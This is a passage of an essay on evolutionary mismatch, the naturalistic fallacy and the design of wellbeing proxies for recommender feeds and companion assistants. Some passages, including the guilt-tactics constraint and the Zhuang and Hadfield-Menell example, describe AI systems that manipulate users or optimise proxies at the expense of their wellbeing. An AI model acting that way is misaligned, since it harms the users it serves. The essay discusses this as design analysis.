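Even if novelty-driven media lowers wellbeing on average, mismatch need not be the reason. Heavy users might be short of sleep. *Impact of Short-Form Videos on Screentime and Sleep* found later bedtimes and moderately shorter sleep among heavy TikTok users. Novels can also keep people up late, and few would call them supernormal stimuli. In the trial by Castelo and colleagues, people without mobile internet slept a little more and spent much more time socialising in person, exercising, being outdoors, reading or doing hobbies. These changes statistically accounted for part of the improvement in wellbeing. Time freed for other activities is a less convincing explanation for the small benefit of leaving Instagram, because people who left it spent as long on their phones as before.

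People may also be caught in a collective trap, using a platform mainly because everyone else does. Each person would be left out if they quit alone, but all of them might be better off if the platform disappeared. No trait has to misfire for this to happen, since joining is a sensible response to what others are doing. A trap could explain why Facebook's arrival made a whole campus worse off, but it can't explain why people feel better when they quit on their own, because their friends are still on the platform.

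Poor content could also explain lower wellbeing. If a feed is full of scams, lies and bad advice, people may suffer because they act on what they read, as they would if the same material arrived by post. The toxicity trial counts against one version of this explanation, but it tested only rudeness, not the quality of information.

These explanations can also be true together. An evolved appetite for novelty might keep people scrolling until two in the morning, and the lost sleep might then lower their wellbeing. Mismatch would explain the late nights, but a platform could detect and reduce the harm by looking at what time people stop scrolling.

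Researchers could separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time and leaving the rest of the feed as it is:

| Change | What it would suggest if wellbeing improved |
|---|---|
| Close the feed at bedtime | Lost sleep was part of the problem |
| Take a whole school off the platform, with much larger benefits than when single pupils leave | Other people's use was part of the problem |
| Replace false or misleading posts with accurate ones that are just as gripping | Poor content was part of the problem |
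| Weaken one cue, such as follower counts or the number of strangers' faces, with the same viewing time and quality of information | The response to that cue was part of the problem |

Only the last change resembles putting white borders on solar panels. The case for mismatch would be stronger if the harm depended on how far the cue exceeded anything in the ancestral environment. Researchers could test this by showing people similar posts from 50, 500 or 5,000 different peers. If comparison with 50 peers did no harm and comparison with 5,000 did a lot of harm, that would fit a trait that evolved in small groups. The case would also be stronger if people chose the feed with the strongest cues even though it left them feeling worse.

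Such a result would still not show whether people evolved or learned to respond to these cues. Researchers could look for the same responses in people who grew up with little media, such as villagers in small-scale societies who are getting their first smartphones. Evolved responses should appear in them too, while responses learned from advertising or competitive schools should be weaker or absent.

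International data make it hard to argue that novelty-driven media lower wellbeing everywhere. According to the World Happiness Report (2026), people under 25 were happier in 2023–2025 than in 2006–2010 in 85 of 136 countries, even though social media had spread across much of the world in that time. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, young people's ratings of their lives fell by an average of 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Rising incomes or better health may have hidden any harm elsewhere. But young people in all these countries presumably share the same evolved responses, so mismatch alone can't explain why ratings fell so much in those four.

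## Does using mismatch findings commit the naturalistic fallacy?

Suppose researchers proved that social media feeds full of strangers make people envious because human minds evolved in small groups. A developer who changed a feed to reduce envy would still be assuming that envy is bad for people, and how envy evolved can't establish that. Critics of evolutionary arguments often say that anyone who ignores this assumption commits the naturalistic fallacy.

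The term "naturalistic fallacy" covers several different mistakes. Curry (2006), in *Who's Afraid of the Naturalistic Fallacy?*, found eight in the literature. They include deriving "ought" from "is", treating goodness as a natural property, assuming that whatever exists ought to exist, and treating an explanation of something as a justification for it. Curry recommends answering the charge with the question "Which one?" For mismatch research, the versions that matter most are Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", Moore's argument against defining "good", and the appeal to nature.

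### From "is" to "ought"

In *A Treatise of Human Nature*, the philosopher David Hume observes that writers on morality move suddenly from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. He wants them to explain how they get an "ought" from premises that don't contain one.

Curry gives a modern example. The biologist E. O. Wilson argued that our genes came from a common pool and will return to one, and concluded that we ought not to endanger the human gene pool. The philosopher Peter Singer pointed out that this doesn't follow without the premise that we ought to protect the long-term survival of our genes, which Wilson had neither stated nor defended.

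Arguments from mismatch research can have the same gap. Here are two arguments about company:

| | Argument from evolution | Argument from harm |
|---|---|---|
| Factual premise | People evolved in small groups of relatives. | Lasting loneliness makes people suffer. |
| Value premise | None | Suffering is bad for people. |
| Conclusion | Living in a small group of relatives is good for people. | Other things being equal, a system that aims at wellbeing should reduce lasting loneliness. |

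The argument from evolution is invalid, because its premise could be true while its conclusion is false. Adding the premise that whatever people evolved with is good for them would make it valid, but that premise is false, because people also evolved with intestinal worms and the deaths of many of their children.

The argument from harm is valid, and its value premise doesn't come from biology. Hume illustrates how such premises work in a later passage that Curry quotes. A man exercises because he wants to stay healthy, and wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful. If asked why he hates pain, he has no further reason to give. Hedonists and desire theorists would defend the value premise in different ways, but neither defence would depend on how loneliness evolved.

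Hume's point allows arguments from evolutionary findings to ethical conclusions, provided they include a value premise. Evolutionary psychologists have sometimes read more into it and cited the fallacy to prevent discussion of what their findings imply for ethics. A technology company could make the same mistake if it answered evidence that its feed was making people miserable by saying that facts alone don't establish what anyone should do. That would be logically correct, but the only missing premise is that the company ought not to make people miserable, which it would find hard to deny.

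Curry defends the use of evolutionary facts, and he also argues that values are products of human passions, which evolved, and that moral values come from the passions that promote the common good. Even if he is right, a designer could not use his theory to determine what is good for an individual user. For example, the taste for sugar and the fear of illness both evolved, and when they conflict, the common good is often not at stake. Curry also denies that everything natural is moral, so his theory does not support the argument from evolution.

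### Moore's open question

The philosopher G. E. Moore introduced the term "naturalistic fallacy" in *Principia Ethica* (1903). In the first chapter, he compares "good" to "yellow". Physicists can describe the light that makes things look yellow, but that light is not what people mean by the word. Similarly, all good things might have some other property, such as being pleasant, without "good" meaning "pleasant". Philosophers commit the fallacy when they name another property of good things and think they have defined "good".

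Moore's argument is known as the open-question argument. If "good" meant "pleasant", asking whether pleasure is good would only be asking whether pleasure is pleasant, and nobody needs to ask that. But people do wonder whether pleasure is good, and they understand each other when they disagree about it. Moore concludes that the two words express different ideas, and he thinks the same test would defeat any other definition of "good".

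Moore was writing about what is good, but his argument also applies to what is good for a particular person. Suppose a designer defines wellbeing as the working of evolved traits, so that contraception counts as a loss of wellbeing. It still makes sense to ask whether a couple who use it are worse off, and most people would say they aren't.

Moore's open-question argument also applies to other definitions of wellbeing. One of his examples is the proposal that "good" means what we desire to desire, which is close to a reflective preference. If the argument works, a designer can't define wellbeing as the satisfaction of reflective preferences either. The designer could still use reflective preferences as a proxy, because a proxy only has to track wellbeing, not be identical to it. For the same reason, the argument doesn't rule out a proxy that includes findings about mismatch.

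Philosophers still disagree about whether Moore's open-question argument works, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005). Some think it begs the question, since a hedonist who defines "good" as "pleasant" will deny that the question is open. A more recent objection is that goodness and pleasure might be the same property even if the words differ in meaning, just as chemists discovered that water is H₂O although "water" doesn't mean "H₂O". Moore's defenders reply that "water" refers to whatever explains the behaviour of the stuff in rivers and lakes, so chemists could discover what that is, but that the meaning of "good" leaves nothing similar to discover.

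A biological definition of wellbeing looks wrong even if Moore's argument fails. Someone might defend it by saying that scientists could discover that wellbeing is the proper working of evolved traits, just as they discovered that water is H2O. Chemists had good evidence for that, because water's composition explains how it behaves. A biological definition would have to explain why some lives go better than others, and it gives the wrong answer in ordinary cases. For example, Cofnas mentions that learning to read in childhood makes some genetically susceptible people short-sighted. He counts this as a mismatch because it impairs the development of their eyes, but few people would conclude that those children would have been better off illiterate.

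### The appeal to nature

In everyday use, the naturalistic fallacy usually means assuming that something is good because it is natural, or bad because it is unnatural. Hume thought that few words were more ambiguous than "nature", and he tried three meanings:

- If "natural" means "not miraculous", everything that happens is natural, vice as much as virtue.
- If it means "usual", heroism is as unnatural as extreme cruelty, because both are rare.
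- If it means "not artificial", no deliberate action is natural, because people act with a purpose in mind.

None of these meanings separates good from bad. They don't separate ancient from modern life very well either, since scrolling through videos is now usual and a forager's bow is artificial.

Mismatch researchers use a more precise standard, whether present conditions resemble those in which a trait evolved. But conditions aren't good just because they resemble the past, any more than events are good just because they aren't miracles. Setting everyone's target in a sleep app at the average for small-scale societies would be an appeal to nature.

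In his second chapter, *Naturalistic Ethics*, Moore examines health, a more tempting case because it seems both natural and obviously good. He distinguishes two meanings of "healthy". It can mean "in a normal state", but then it is an open question whether health is always good, since the talents of Socrates and Shakespeare were far from normal. It can also mean "in a good state", which makes health good by definition, but then biologists can't tell who is healthy just by finding out what is normal. Moore doesn't deny that health is good, but he objects to people who switch between the two meanings.

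"Mismatch" has a similar ambiguity. Lloyd and colleagues include harm in their definition, so a mismatch in their sense is bad by some standard. Cofnas leaves harm out so that he can ask whether a departure from ancestral conditions is good or bad. A campaigner could show that endless video feeds are a mismatch in Cofnas's sense and then, without giving any evidence of harm, call them harmful because mismatches are harmful in Lloyd and colleagues' sense.

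Moore also discusses people who recommend a simple life because we naturally need only a few things. He replies that something necessary for survival isn't therefore better than something unnecessary, such as the study of metaphysics. He adds that life may be worth living only because it lets us study metaphysics. The same point applies to a wellbeing proxy that included only sleep, movement and company, since a person could score well on all three and have nothing they cared about doing.

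### Fitness without wellbeing

A designer could avoid all of these mistakes and still have a problem if they reason that a trait worked well in the ancestral environment, that a new feature stops it from working as it did, and that people are therefore probably worse off. This argument assumes that a trait that worked well was good for the people who had it, even though it doesn't define wellbeing in biological terms or assume that everything natural is good. But natural selection favoured the trait because it helped them or their relatives survive and have children, which is not the same as being good for them.

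Moore made a similar point about "survival of the fittest", which he took to mean only "the survival of the fittest to survive". If the earth cooled, a species we consider far inferior to ourselves might outlast us, and Darwin's theory would explain that outcome just as well.

Cofnas gives the example of mice that have evolved mechanisms for escaping from cats. If the mice live somewhere without cats, these mechanisms no longer do what they evolved to do. That is a mismatch by his definition, but the mice are better off.

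Cofnas's example about people is depression, which some researchers think evolved to make people withdraw from hopeless goals. He thinks an environment that never triggered depression would be good, other things being equal, even though depression could no longer serve that function. A society in which people rarely had to pursue hopeless goals would be a clear improvement. But other things may not be equal when an AI assistant keeps someone cheerful while they spend their savings on a hopeless business, because it removes the warning and leaves the problem. The same is true of an AI companion that relieves loneliness in someone who could have made friends.

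A novel condition that does harm may still be good overall. People who spend most of their time indoors or covered up burn more easily when they go out in the sun. Cofnas accepts that sunburn is bad but thinks houses and clothes may benefit people on the whole. Similarly, evidence that one feature of a video feed harms people through mismatch would be a reason to change that feature, but it wouldn't show that people would be better off without the feed.

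Health is more closely related to fitness than wellbeing is, but Morris shows that even health can vary without affecting fitness. He imagines a 30-year-old woman who has no children, has had her tubes tied and is an only child of only children. Her fitness is close to zero, and her health could improve or collapse without changing it. Short-sighted people who wear glasses may have as many children as anyone else.

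A proposal for preventing breast cancer shows how hard it can be to say what would count as restoring ancestral conditions. Women in forager societies usually have more children, have them earlier and breastfeed for longer than women elsewhere, so they have fewer menstrual cycles, perhaps fewer than 100 in a lifetime. Cells in the reproductive organs divide during each cycle, and each division can cause a cancerous mutation. Some researchers have therefore suggested that women use certain contraceptive pills to reproduce the ancestral pattern of hormones, although others think the evidence doesn't support this. Such a pill would restore one ancestral condition but reduce fitness by preventing pregnancy. Comparing women's lives with those of foragers would therefore give conflicting answers about whether the pill was good for them, and a designer would have to look at their health and what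 they wanted instead.

The optimal environment, by the standard Morris proposes in *Stranger in a strange land*, is the one that maximizes fitness. For a man today, that might be a world in which every fertility clinic used his sperm. Most men would probably not consider this the best possible life.

### How much does the gap weaken the evidence?

The gap between fitness and wellbeing doesn't make mismatch findings worthless as evidence. Their value depends on how often people are worse off when a trait stops having its evolved effects. Let m be the probability that a new feature stops a trait from having those effects. Let a be the probability that the feature lowers wellbeing if it does stop the trait, and b the probability that it lowers wellbeing if it doesn't. Then:

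P(wellbeing falls) = m × a + (1 − m) × b

Suppose that b is 20%, and that research on a feature raises m from 10% to 90%. These figures are invented, as are the values of a in the table:

| Chance of lower wellbeing if the trait loses its effects (a) | Before the research | After the research |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 38% |
| 25% | 20.5% | 24.5% |
| 20% | 20% | 20% |

If a is only slightly higher than b, researchers can become almost certain of the mismatch and still learn little about wellbeing. Nobody seems to have estimated a and b for changes in human environments, and a surely differs from trait to trait. It would be low for responses like a mouse's fear of cats, which are useful only when something has gone wrong. It would be higher for digestion, because people who can't digest their food soon feel ill.

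Morris avoids the problem by using mismatch only to decide where to look. Scurvy is his clearest example. Most mammals make their own vitamin C, but our primate ancestors lost this ability, presumably because they ate plenty of fruit. People on long sea voyages without fresh food can therefore develop scurvy. A comparison with the ancestral diet suggests giving them fruit and vegetables, and doctors can then see whether they recover without having to find out whether scurvy reduced their fitness.

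This method is sound, but researchers can often do without it. For example, the naval surgeon James Lind tested citrus fruit on sailors with scurvy in 1747, more than a century before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

### Why have we not already evolved that way?

Evolved arrangements deserve some respect, and critics of the appeal to nature go too far if they deny this. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg argue that human bodies and minds are complex systems that we understand poorly, so attempts to improve them often fail or backfire. They therefore suggest asking, of any proposed human enhancement, why we have not already evolved to be that way if the change would be an improvement. If nobody has a good answer, they would presume that the change is a bad idea.

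They accept three main kinds of answer, two of which bear directly on mismatch. *The Evolutionary Heuristic and Rationality Techniques*, a forum post about their method, quotes their names for these two. "Changed tradeoffs" means that people evolved in one kind of environment and now live in another. "Value discordance" means that people want something other than what natural selection favours. The third is that natural selection could not have produced the change, for example because the change requires materials that no organism can make.

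Bostrom and Sandberg's "changed tradeoffs" are close to what mismatch researchers study, and their "value discordance" is the gap between fitness and wellbeing. They therefore treat evolution as a reason for caution, but do not assume that an evolved condition is the best one for us.

Their question is about changing people. An AI system mostly changes people's surroundings, but a designer could adapt the question. Suppose an assistant encouraged its users to sleep an hour longer than foragers do. The designer would ask why people in small-scale societies don't already sleep longer, if longer sleep is better. They may have to stay alert for danger, which matters less in a locked flat. Natural selection may also have favoured short sleep for reasons other than health, as Samson and McKinnon suggest. Either explanation would remove the presumption in favour of the foragers' average, and the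 designer would then need ordinary medical evidence about how long people should sleep.

Both answers could be just-so stories, which is a weakness of the method. Bostrom and Sandberg's question is a reasonable way to find risks before a trial, but the trial is still necessary even if the answer is clever.

The question is also little help to companies defending their current feeds. Natural selection has had millions of years to remove people whose hearts or eyes worked badly, but almost no time to act on people's responses to recommender systems. Caution about complex evolved systems would, if anything, favour changing people's surroundings slowly and watching what happens.

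### Foot, Haybron and Wakefield

Some philosophers separate nature and goodness less sharply than Moore did. If one of their theories made evolutionary history part of what wellbeing is, a designer might be able to use mismatch to define it.

Philippa Foot, in *Natural Goodness* (2001), judges living things by what members of their species need to live as that species does. An oak with shallow roots is defective because oaks need deep ones to stay upright. Wolves hunt in packs, so there is something wrong with a wolf that shares the food but doesn't join the hunt. Foot argues that human virtues fit the same pattern. People need to rely on each other's promises, for example, so someone who never keeps them has a defect.

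Foot distinguishes her theory from evolutionary biology, although it may look like a philosophical basis for mismatch research. Biologists who call a trait an adaptation are making a claim about a species' history, while Foot is concerned with what the trait does in the lives of the species' present members. She also denies that choosing to be childless is a defect, because there is more to a good human life than survival and reproduction. On her view, company could be a human need whether or not loneliness evolved as a warning.

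Haybron's theory of wellbeing as self-fulfilment also appeals to nature, but mainly to the individual's nature. Someone with a solitary temperament might do well in a cottage miles from anyone, even if most humans would be wretched there. Evolutionary history could help explain why most people need company, and so give an assistant a reasonable first guess about a new user. But that history would be evidence about what the user is like, so the assistant should drop the guess if the user turns out to be different.

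Jerome Wakefield, who studies the concept of mental disorder, gives evolutionary history the largest role. In 1992 he defined a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction is the failure of some mechanism in a person to do what it evolved to do, so researchers need to know about the evolutionary past to identify one. But a dysfunction is a disorder only if it is also harmful, and for Wakefield that depends on the values of the person's society.

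Wakefield also doesn't regard mismatch as a dysfunction in itself. When someone eats too many sweets, their taste for sugar may be working exactly as it evolved to, but in a world with too much sugar. Similarly, a person who scrolls until two in the morning may have no disorder. The distinction between mismatch and dysfunction helps a doctor make a diagnosis, but a wellbeing measure should count the person's exhaustion whether or not they have a disorder.

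A thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson helps test whether evolutionary history matters in itself. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact copy of him. The copy has no ancestors and therefore no evolved functions that could fail, so on Wakefield's definition it could never have a disorder. Yet if it were lonely or exhausted, it would presumably feel as bad as Davidson would.

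Loneliness would likewise harm ordinary people even if the evolutionary account of it were wrong. Evolutionary history can explain why something is bad for people and help researchers predict it, but none of these theories gives a good reason to think that history is what makes it bad.

### Evolution as a sign and as a guide

Moore himself allowed evolution some uses in ethics, and two of them resemble the more modest roles for mismatch findings, as evidence of harm and as a guide to what to measure. In *Naturalistic Ethics* he accepts that being more evolved could be a sign of being better, if we have first worked out what "better" means. He also accepts that evolutionary theory can help people discover what is possible and how to achieve it.

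Moore doubted that a sign would be of much use to anyone who already knew what was good, but his doubt is less convincing when applied to software. A developer may know that users should not be miserable a year from now and still have to choose a design this week. Until a long trial produces results, an imperfect sign of harm is better than none.

The objections leave the three roles in different positions:

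| Objection | Mismatch defines wellbeing | Mismatch is evidence of harm | Mismatch suggests what to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is" does not imply "ought" | Fails unless someone defends the definition on other grounds | Survives if someone states and defends a value premise | Survives |
| Moore's open question | Fails if Moore's argument is sound | Survives | Survives |
| The appeal to nature | Fails | Survives if the evidence is more than a difference from the past | Survives |
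| Selection favours fitness, not wellbeing | Fails | Survives in a weaker form that depends on the trait | Survives, though some searches will find nothing |

Mismatch findings are most secure as evidence about wellbeing when the evolved response is itself painful, as loneliness is, because nobody has to infer harm from a loss of function. But in those cases, an AI system could learn most of what it needs by asking people how they feel.

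## How could mismatch findings be turned into a wellbeing proxy?

A platform can't ask people how they feel after every video, and by the time exhaustion or loneliness appears in a survey, the system has made thousands more choices. Designers therefore need an earlier signal. Mismatch research suggests several, and psychologists have combined some of them into a questionnaire.

### A ready-made scale

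*Mind the gap* (O, Aspden and colleagues, 2024) presents the evolutionary mismatched lifestyle scale, 36 statements meant to measure how far a person's way of life departs from ancestral conditions. People rate their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more mismatch. In the final study, 552 UK adults also completed a standard questionnaire on mental wellbeing.

| Part of the scale | Statements | Example | Correlation with mental wellbeing |
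|---|---|---|---|
| Social support | 7 | Having few close friends to count on | −0.52 |
| Physical activity | 4 | Exercising for less than half an hour a day | −0.35 |
| Home environment | 5 | Not knowing most people in the neighbourhood | −0.31 |
| Diet | 5 | Eating a lot of sugary food | −0.30 |
| Romantic and sexual relationships | 6 | Usually sleeping alone | −0.28 |
| Social media use | 6 | Comparing one's life with other people's | −0.24 |
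| Vanity | 3 | Looking in the mirror | −0.10 |
| Whole scale | 36 | | −0.53 |

The whole scale accounts for 28% of the variation in mental wellbeing (0.53 squared), which is a lot for a questionnaire about lifestyle. This doesn't show that an assistant would improve its users' wellbeing by lowering their scores, because participants answered both questionnaires only once, at the same time. Someone who is depressed may stop exercising and seeing friends, and may also judge their friends to be less dependable than they are. O and colleagues accept that their data can't show whether mismatch causes poor health.

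The strongest correlation, between social support and wellbeing, may also be partly due to overlapping questions. The social support part covers whether people have friends and relatives they can count on, and the wellbeing questionnaire includes items on whether they have been feeling loved and close to other people.

The weights are arbitrary too. The total is the average of the seven parts, so vanity counts as much as social support. Since vanity has only three statements, looking in the mirror a lot adds more than twice as much to the total as having few close friends. Most of the scale also adds little to the prediction. If social support and physical activity were the only two parts, and each had the same spread, the published correlations imply that their average would correlate with mental wellbeing at

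−(0.52 + 0.35) / √(2 + 2 × 0.26) = −0.55

where 0.26 is the correlation between the two parts. That is slightly stronger than the correlation for all seven.

It isn't clear that the scale measures mismatch. Scores were unrelated to how urban people's surroundings were (r = 0.02), although living among strangers in a city is a standard example of mismatch. O and colleagues expected a weak relation, because cities also have hospitals and the scale covers only harmful departures from ancestral life. But if researchers choose habits they already think are harmful, a correlation with poor health is little evidence about evolution. The total score correlates about as strongly with an ordinary healthy-lifestyle questionnaire (−0.52). In a pilot study, 15 members of the public rated 88 of the 89 draft statements poorly on average as measures of how natural or unnatural someone's environment was.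 The researchers decided the concept had been too abstract for them and went ahead.

Using the scale as a target would also lead to strange advice. The scale counts frequent texting as a mismatch, yet students who texted a fellow student every day became less lonely. Having to find one's own partner counts too, so an assistant could improve a user's score by recommending an arranged marriage. The scale also omits sleep, despite good experimental evidence that poor sleep is harmful.

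### From a mismatch to a measure

The scale is more useful as a list of things to investigate. A designer could go from such a list to a proxy in five steps:

1. Use mismatch research to list conditions that might harm people.
2. Keep those for which experiments show that changing the condition changes wellbeing, or at least health.
3. Find a signal of the condition that the system can observe.
4. Test in experiments whether changes in the signal predict wellbeing months later.
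5. Decide what role the signal should have.

Nobody seems to have taken mismatch findings through all five steps, but platforms and statisticians already use most of them for other purposes.

The possible roles for a signal differ in how strongly the system optimizes it. An objective is what the system maximizes, and a constraint is a limit it has to respect while doing so. A monitored outcome doesn't affect the system's choices, but people track it and change the system if it gets worse. By Goodhart's law, the more strongly a system optimizes a signal, the more likely that signal is to stop tracking wellbeing, so a signal backed by weak evidence should only be monitored.

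| Candidate | Evidence from experiments | Signal | Role it could have now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost sleep | Restricting or mistiming sleep harms attention and physical health | Use of the app after the user's bedtime | Constraint |
| Too little movement | Exercise reduces symptoms in people with depression | Minutes of activity, if the user shares them | Monitored outcome |
| Loneliness | Hours of isolation make people lonelier, and contact with a peer can help | Occasional survey questions | Monitored outcome |
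| Comparison with too many strangers | No trial has isolated the cue | Number of strangers' faces in the feed | None until a trial supports it |

Mismatch research is useful mostly at the first step. After that, a candidate proxy has to be judged on other evidence. Hours spent sitting, for example, would probably fail at the second step.

### When can a short-term signal stand in for later wellbeing?

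In statistics, a surrogate is an early measure used in place of a later outcome. Doctors, for example, use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes. Online platforms use surrogates constantly, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), which reports the conclusions of a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and 4 universities. A platform's experiments typically last three days to three months, which is too short to observe most of the results companies care about.

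Let A be a change to a feed, S the short-term signal and Y wellbeing six months later. The signal is a valid surrogate if, once we know S, knowing whether the user had the change tells us nothing more about Y:

P(Y | S, A) = P(Y | S)

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists two further conditions. First, no unmeasured factor may influence both who gets the change and what their outcomes are. Random assignment ensures this. Second, the relation between S and Y must be the same in the new experiment as in the data researchers used to estimate it.

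The equation fails if the change affects wellbeing by a route that bypasses the signal. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that cut late-night viewing by 30 minutes raised later wellbeing by 0.04 standard deviations. A platform now tries locking its app at midnight. Late-night viewing again falls by 30 minutes, so the signal predicts the same gain. But the lock also blocks messages, and losing late conversations with friends lowers wellbeing by 0.06. The true effect is 0.04 − 0.06 = −0.02, so the signal gets even the direction wrong. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. (The numbers are invented.)

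An unmeasured cause of both the signal and the outcome can also mislead researchers. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), ignoring such causes leads to overestimates of long-term effects. For example, people who scroll late at night may do so because they are already unhappy, and a platform relying on non-experimental data would then overestimate the benefit of stopping them. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

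Results from experiments are more encouraging. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) compared early and late results from 200 tests at Netflix in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*. Conclusions from 14 days of data matched those from day 63 about 95% of the time. That figure overstates how useful the early data is, since the conclusions also match when a change has no clear effect at either date. The early data identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that the day-63 results would have justified launching.

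The workshop's experts also thought that effects rarely change direction over time, but changes to the quality of content are one exception. When Facebook stopped penalising clickbait and similar content for some users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. When it sent people only the notifications most relevant to them, they spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. Designers who want to improve wellbeing will often make changes of this kind. In all these cases, the long-term outcome was use of the product, and nobody has shown that early signals predict wellbeing equally well.

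The experts say that measuring the long-term outcome early is often hard to improve on as a surrogate. For wellbeing, that would mean asking users the same question after two weeks that researchers will ask after six months. This is a sensible default, but it could fail with AI companions, for example, because users can feel less lonely after each session without any benefit building up.

Only long experiments can settle whether a surrogate works, and they need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, which would be large for a ranking change, researchers need roughly

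2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.05² ≈ 6,300

people in each group at the end. In the six-month re-ranking experiment by Stray and colleagues, 16,823 people answered the first survey and 3,739 answered the last. Comparing people with their own earlier answers reduces the number needed, and a large platform could recruit far more users than a university team can.

Learning the weights of a combined measure takes even more experiments. A team that relies on experiments alone needs at least as many long experiments as the measure has components. For the mismatch scale, that means at least seven if the components are its parts, or 36 if they are its separate statements. This is a good reason to keep a proxy short.

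### A video feed with a limit on lost sleep

Suppose a video platform has found that late-night use of its app costs people sleep, and that sleep lost in this way predicts lower wellbeing months later. It already asks some users the next morning whether the videos they saw were worth their time, and has a model that predicts the answers on a scale from 1 to 5. It could then set its feed the following problem:

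- **Objective:** maximize the average predicted answer.
- **Constraint:** displace no more than 10 minutes of sleep per user per night, on average.

The usual way to solve such a problem is to put a price, λ, on each minute of displaced sleep:

score = predicted satisfaction − λ × minutes of sleep displaced

The platform raises λ until the average falls to the limit. Engineers call λ a Lagrange multiplier.

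Suppose it is 11.40 p.m. and a user who wants to be asleep by now opens the app. The feed can show three of five videos. The numbers are invented, and each video's minutes include any further viewing it leads to.

| Video | Predicted satisfaction | Sleep displaced (minutes) | Score if λ = 0 | Score if λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episode of a thriller | 4.6 | 9 | 4.60 (1st) | 3.88 (5th) |
| Heated debate | 4.4 | 6 | 4.40 (2nd) | 3.92 (3rd) |
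| Clip from a friend | 4.3 | 2 | 4.30 (3rd) | 4.14 (1st) |
| Quick recipe | 4.1 | 1 | 4.10 (4th) | 4.02 (2nd) |
| Piano piece | 3.9 | 0 | 3.90 (5th) | 3.90 (4th) |

Without the constraint, the feed shows the thriller, the debate and the friend's clip, which average 4.43 in satisfaction and together displace 17 minutes of sleep. With λ at 0.08, the feed shows the friend's clip, the recipe and the debate, which average 4.27 and displace 9 minutes. The user gives up a little satisfaction for 8 more minutes of sleep. At noon none of the videos displaces sleep, so the thriller comes first again.

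The platform would have to estimate the minutes of lost sleep by experiment. It could withhold the thriller from a random half of the people who would otherwise see it at that hour, and compare when the two groups stop watching. If the thriller keeps people on the app 12 minutes longer, and three quarters of any extra late viewing comes out of sleep among volunteers who share their sleep data, then the thriller displaces 9 minutes of sleep.

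Short-video platforms already use this kind of constrained optimization, though for other purposes. *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation* (2023) describes a live system that maximizes watch time while maintaining users' interactions with videos. Stronger constraints reduced watch time. In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation* (2022), the engineers kept the multiplier fixed because they found it hard to specify a limit. Unlike a fixed limit, a fixed multiplier would let the feed keep people up later and later if producers made ever more gripping thrillers, because predicted satisfaction would rise until it outweighed the penalty for lost sleep.

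The limit is also why sleep works better here as a constraint than as part of the objective. Once a user loses little sleep to the app, the system gains nothing more by making them sleep longer.

The platform could set the limit by testing 5, 10 and 20 minutes on different groups of users and seeing which group is doing best six months later. Heavy users also need a separate limit. If 5% of users lose two hours a night and the rest lose 4 minutes, the average is 9.8 minutes, so the feed would meet a 10-minute limit despite the heavy users' losses.

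Satisfaction would need testing too. Cunningham and colleagues report that at several platforms, predicted answers to at least one survey about individual items correlated with long-term retention. Predicted answers to other such surveys did not, and the difference depended partly on how the questions were worded. These findings don't establish whether any of the answers predict wellbeing.

### An assistant used for company

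The equivalent for an assistant is harder to design, because it is less clear which signal it should maximize. Ratings of how engaging the assistant is are a poor choice, since a friendly model's early appeal fades. Kirk and colleagues also asked participants after each conversation how helpful the model had been. Relationship-seeking models scored no higher on helpfulness than relationship-avoiding ones (a difference of 0.2 points out of 100), and the difference stayed stable over the month. Helpfulness ratings are therefore less likely to reward charm, although the trial didn't test whether they predict wellbeing.

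Time spent with other people is a plausible thing to monitor, since heavier Character.AI users in the survey by Zhang and colleagues spent less of it. People who spent more time with others also reported higher wellbeing, but the wellbeing questionnaire covers social as well as psychological wellbeing, so that link may have the same overlap problem as the mismatch scale.

A first version might look like this:

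| Role | Measure | When |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Did the conversation help with what the user wanted? | A few days later |
| Constraint | No use of guilt or similar tactics when the user wants to leave | Every conversation |
| Constraint | A cap on how strongly the model seeks a relationship | Every conversation |
| Monitored outcome | Loneliness, time with others and attempts to contact people | After 3, 6 and 12 months |

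Contact with others should not be the assistant's objective, at least for now. An assistant rewarded whenever its user met someone would have an incentive to nag a widow about seeing friends who have died, or to send a frightened person back to an abusive partner. The developer could still monitor contact and act on the results. For instance, it could decide in advance to withdraw any version whose users see noticeably less of other people after six months than users of the previous version do, unless they are also less lonely.

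### Values missing from the objective

Sleep and satisfaction are only two of the things that matter to people, and a feed that pursues them may sacrifice others. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this problem mathematically. One of their examples is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the wellbeing of the community (D). The total value is

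U = A + B + C + D

Attention and screen space are limited, so the attributes compete:

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality most easily, so they tell the system to maximize A + B. Suppose that it starts from a feed with plenty of diversity and community wellbeing:

| Stage | A | B | C | D | Proxy (A + B) | Total value (U) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
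| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy works, because the system gives up a little diversity for a lot of revenue. After the midway point, the proxy keeps rising while the total falls, and the feed ends up worse than it began. A team that checked only the early results would have concluded that the proxy was good.

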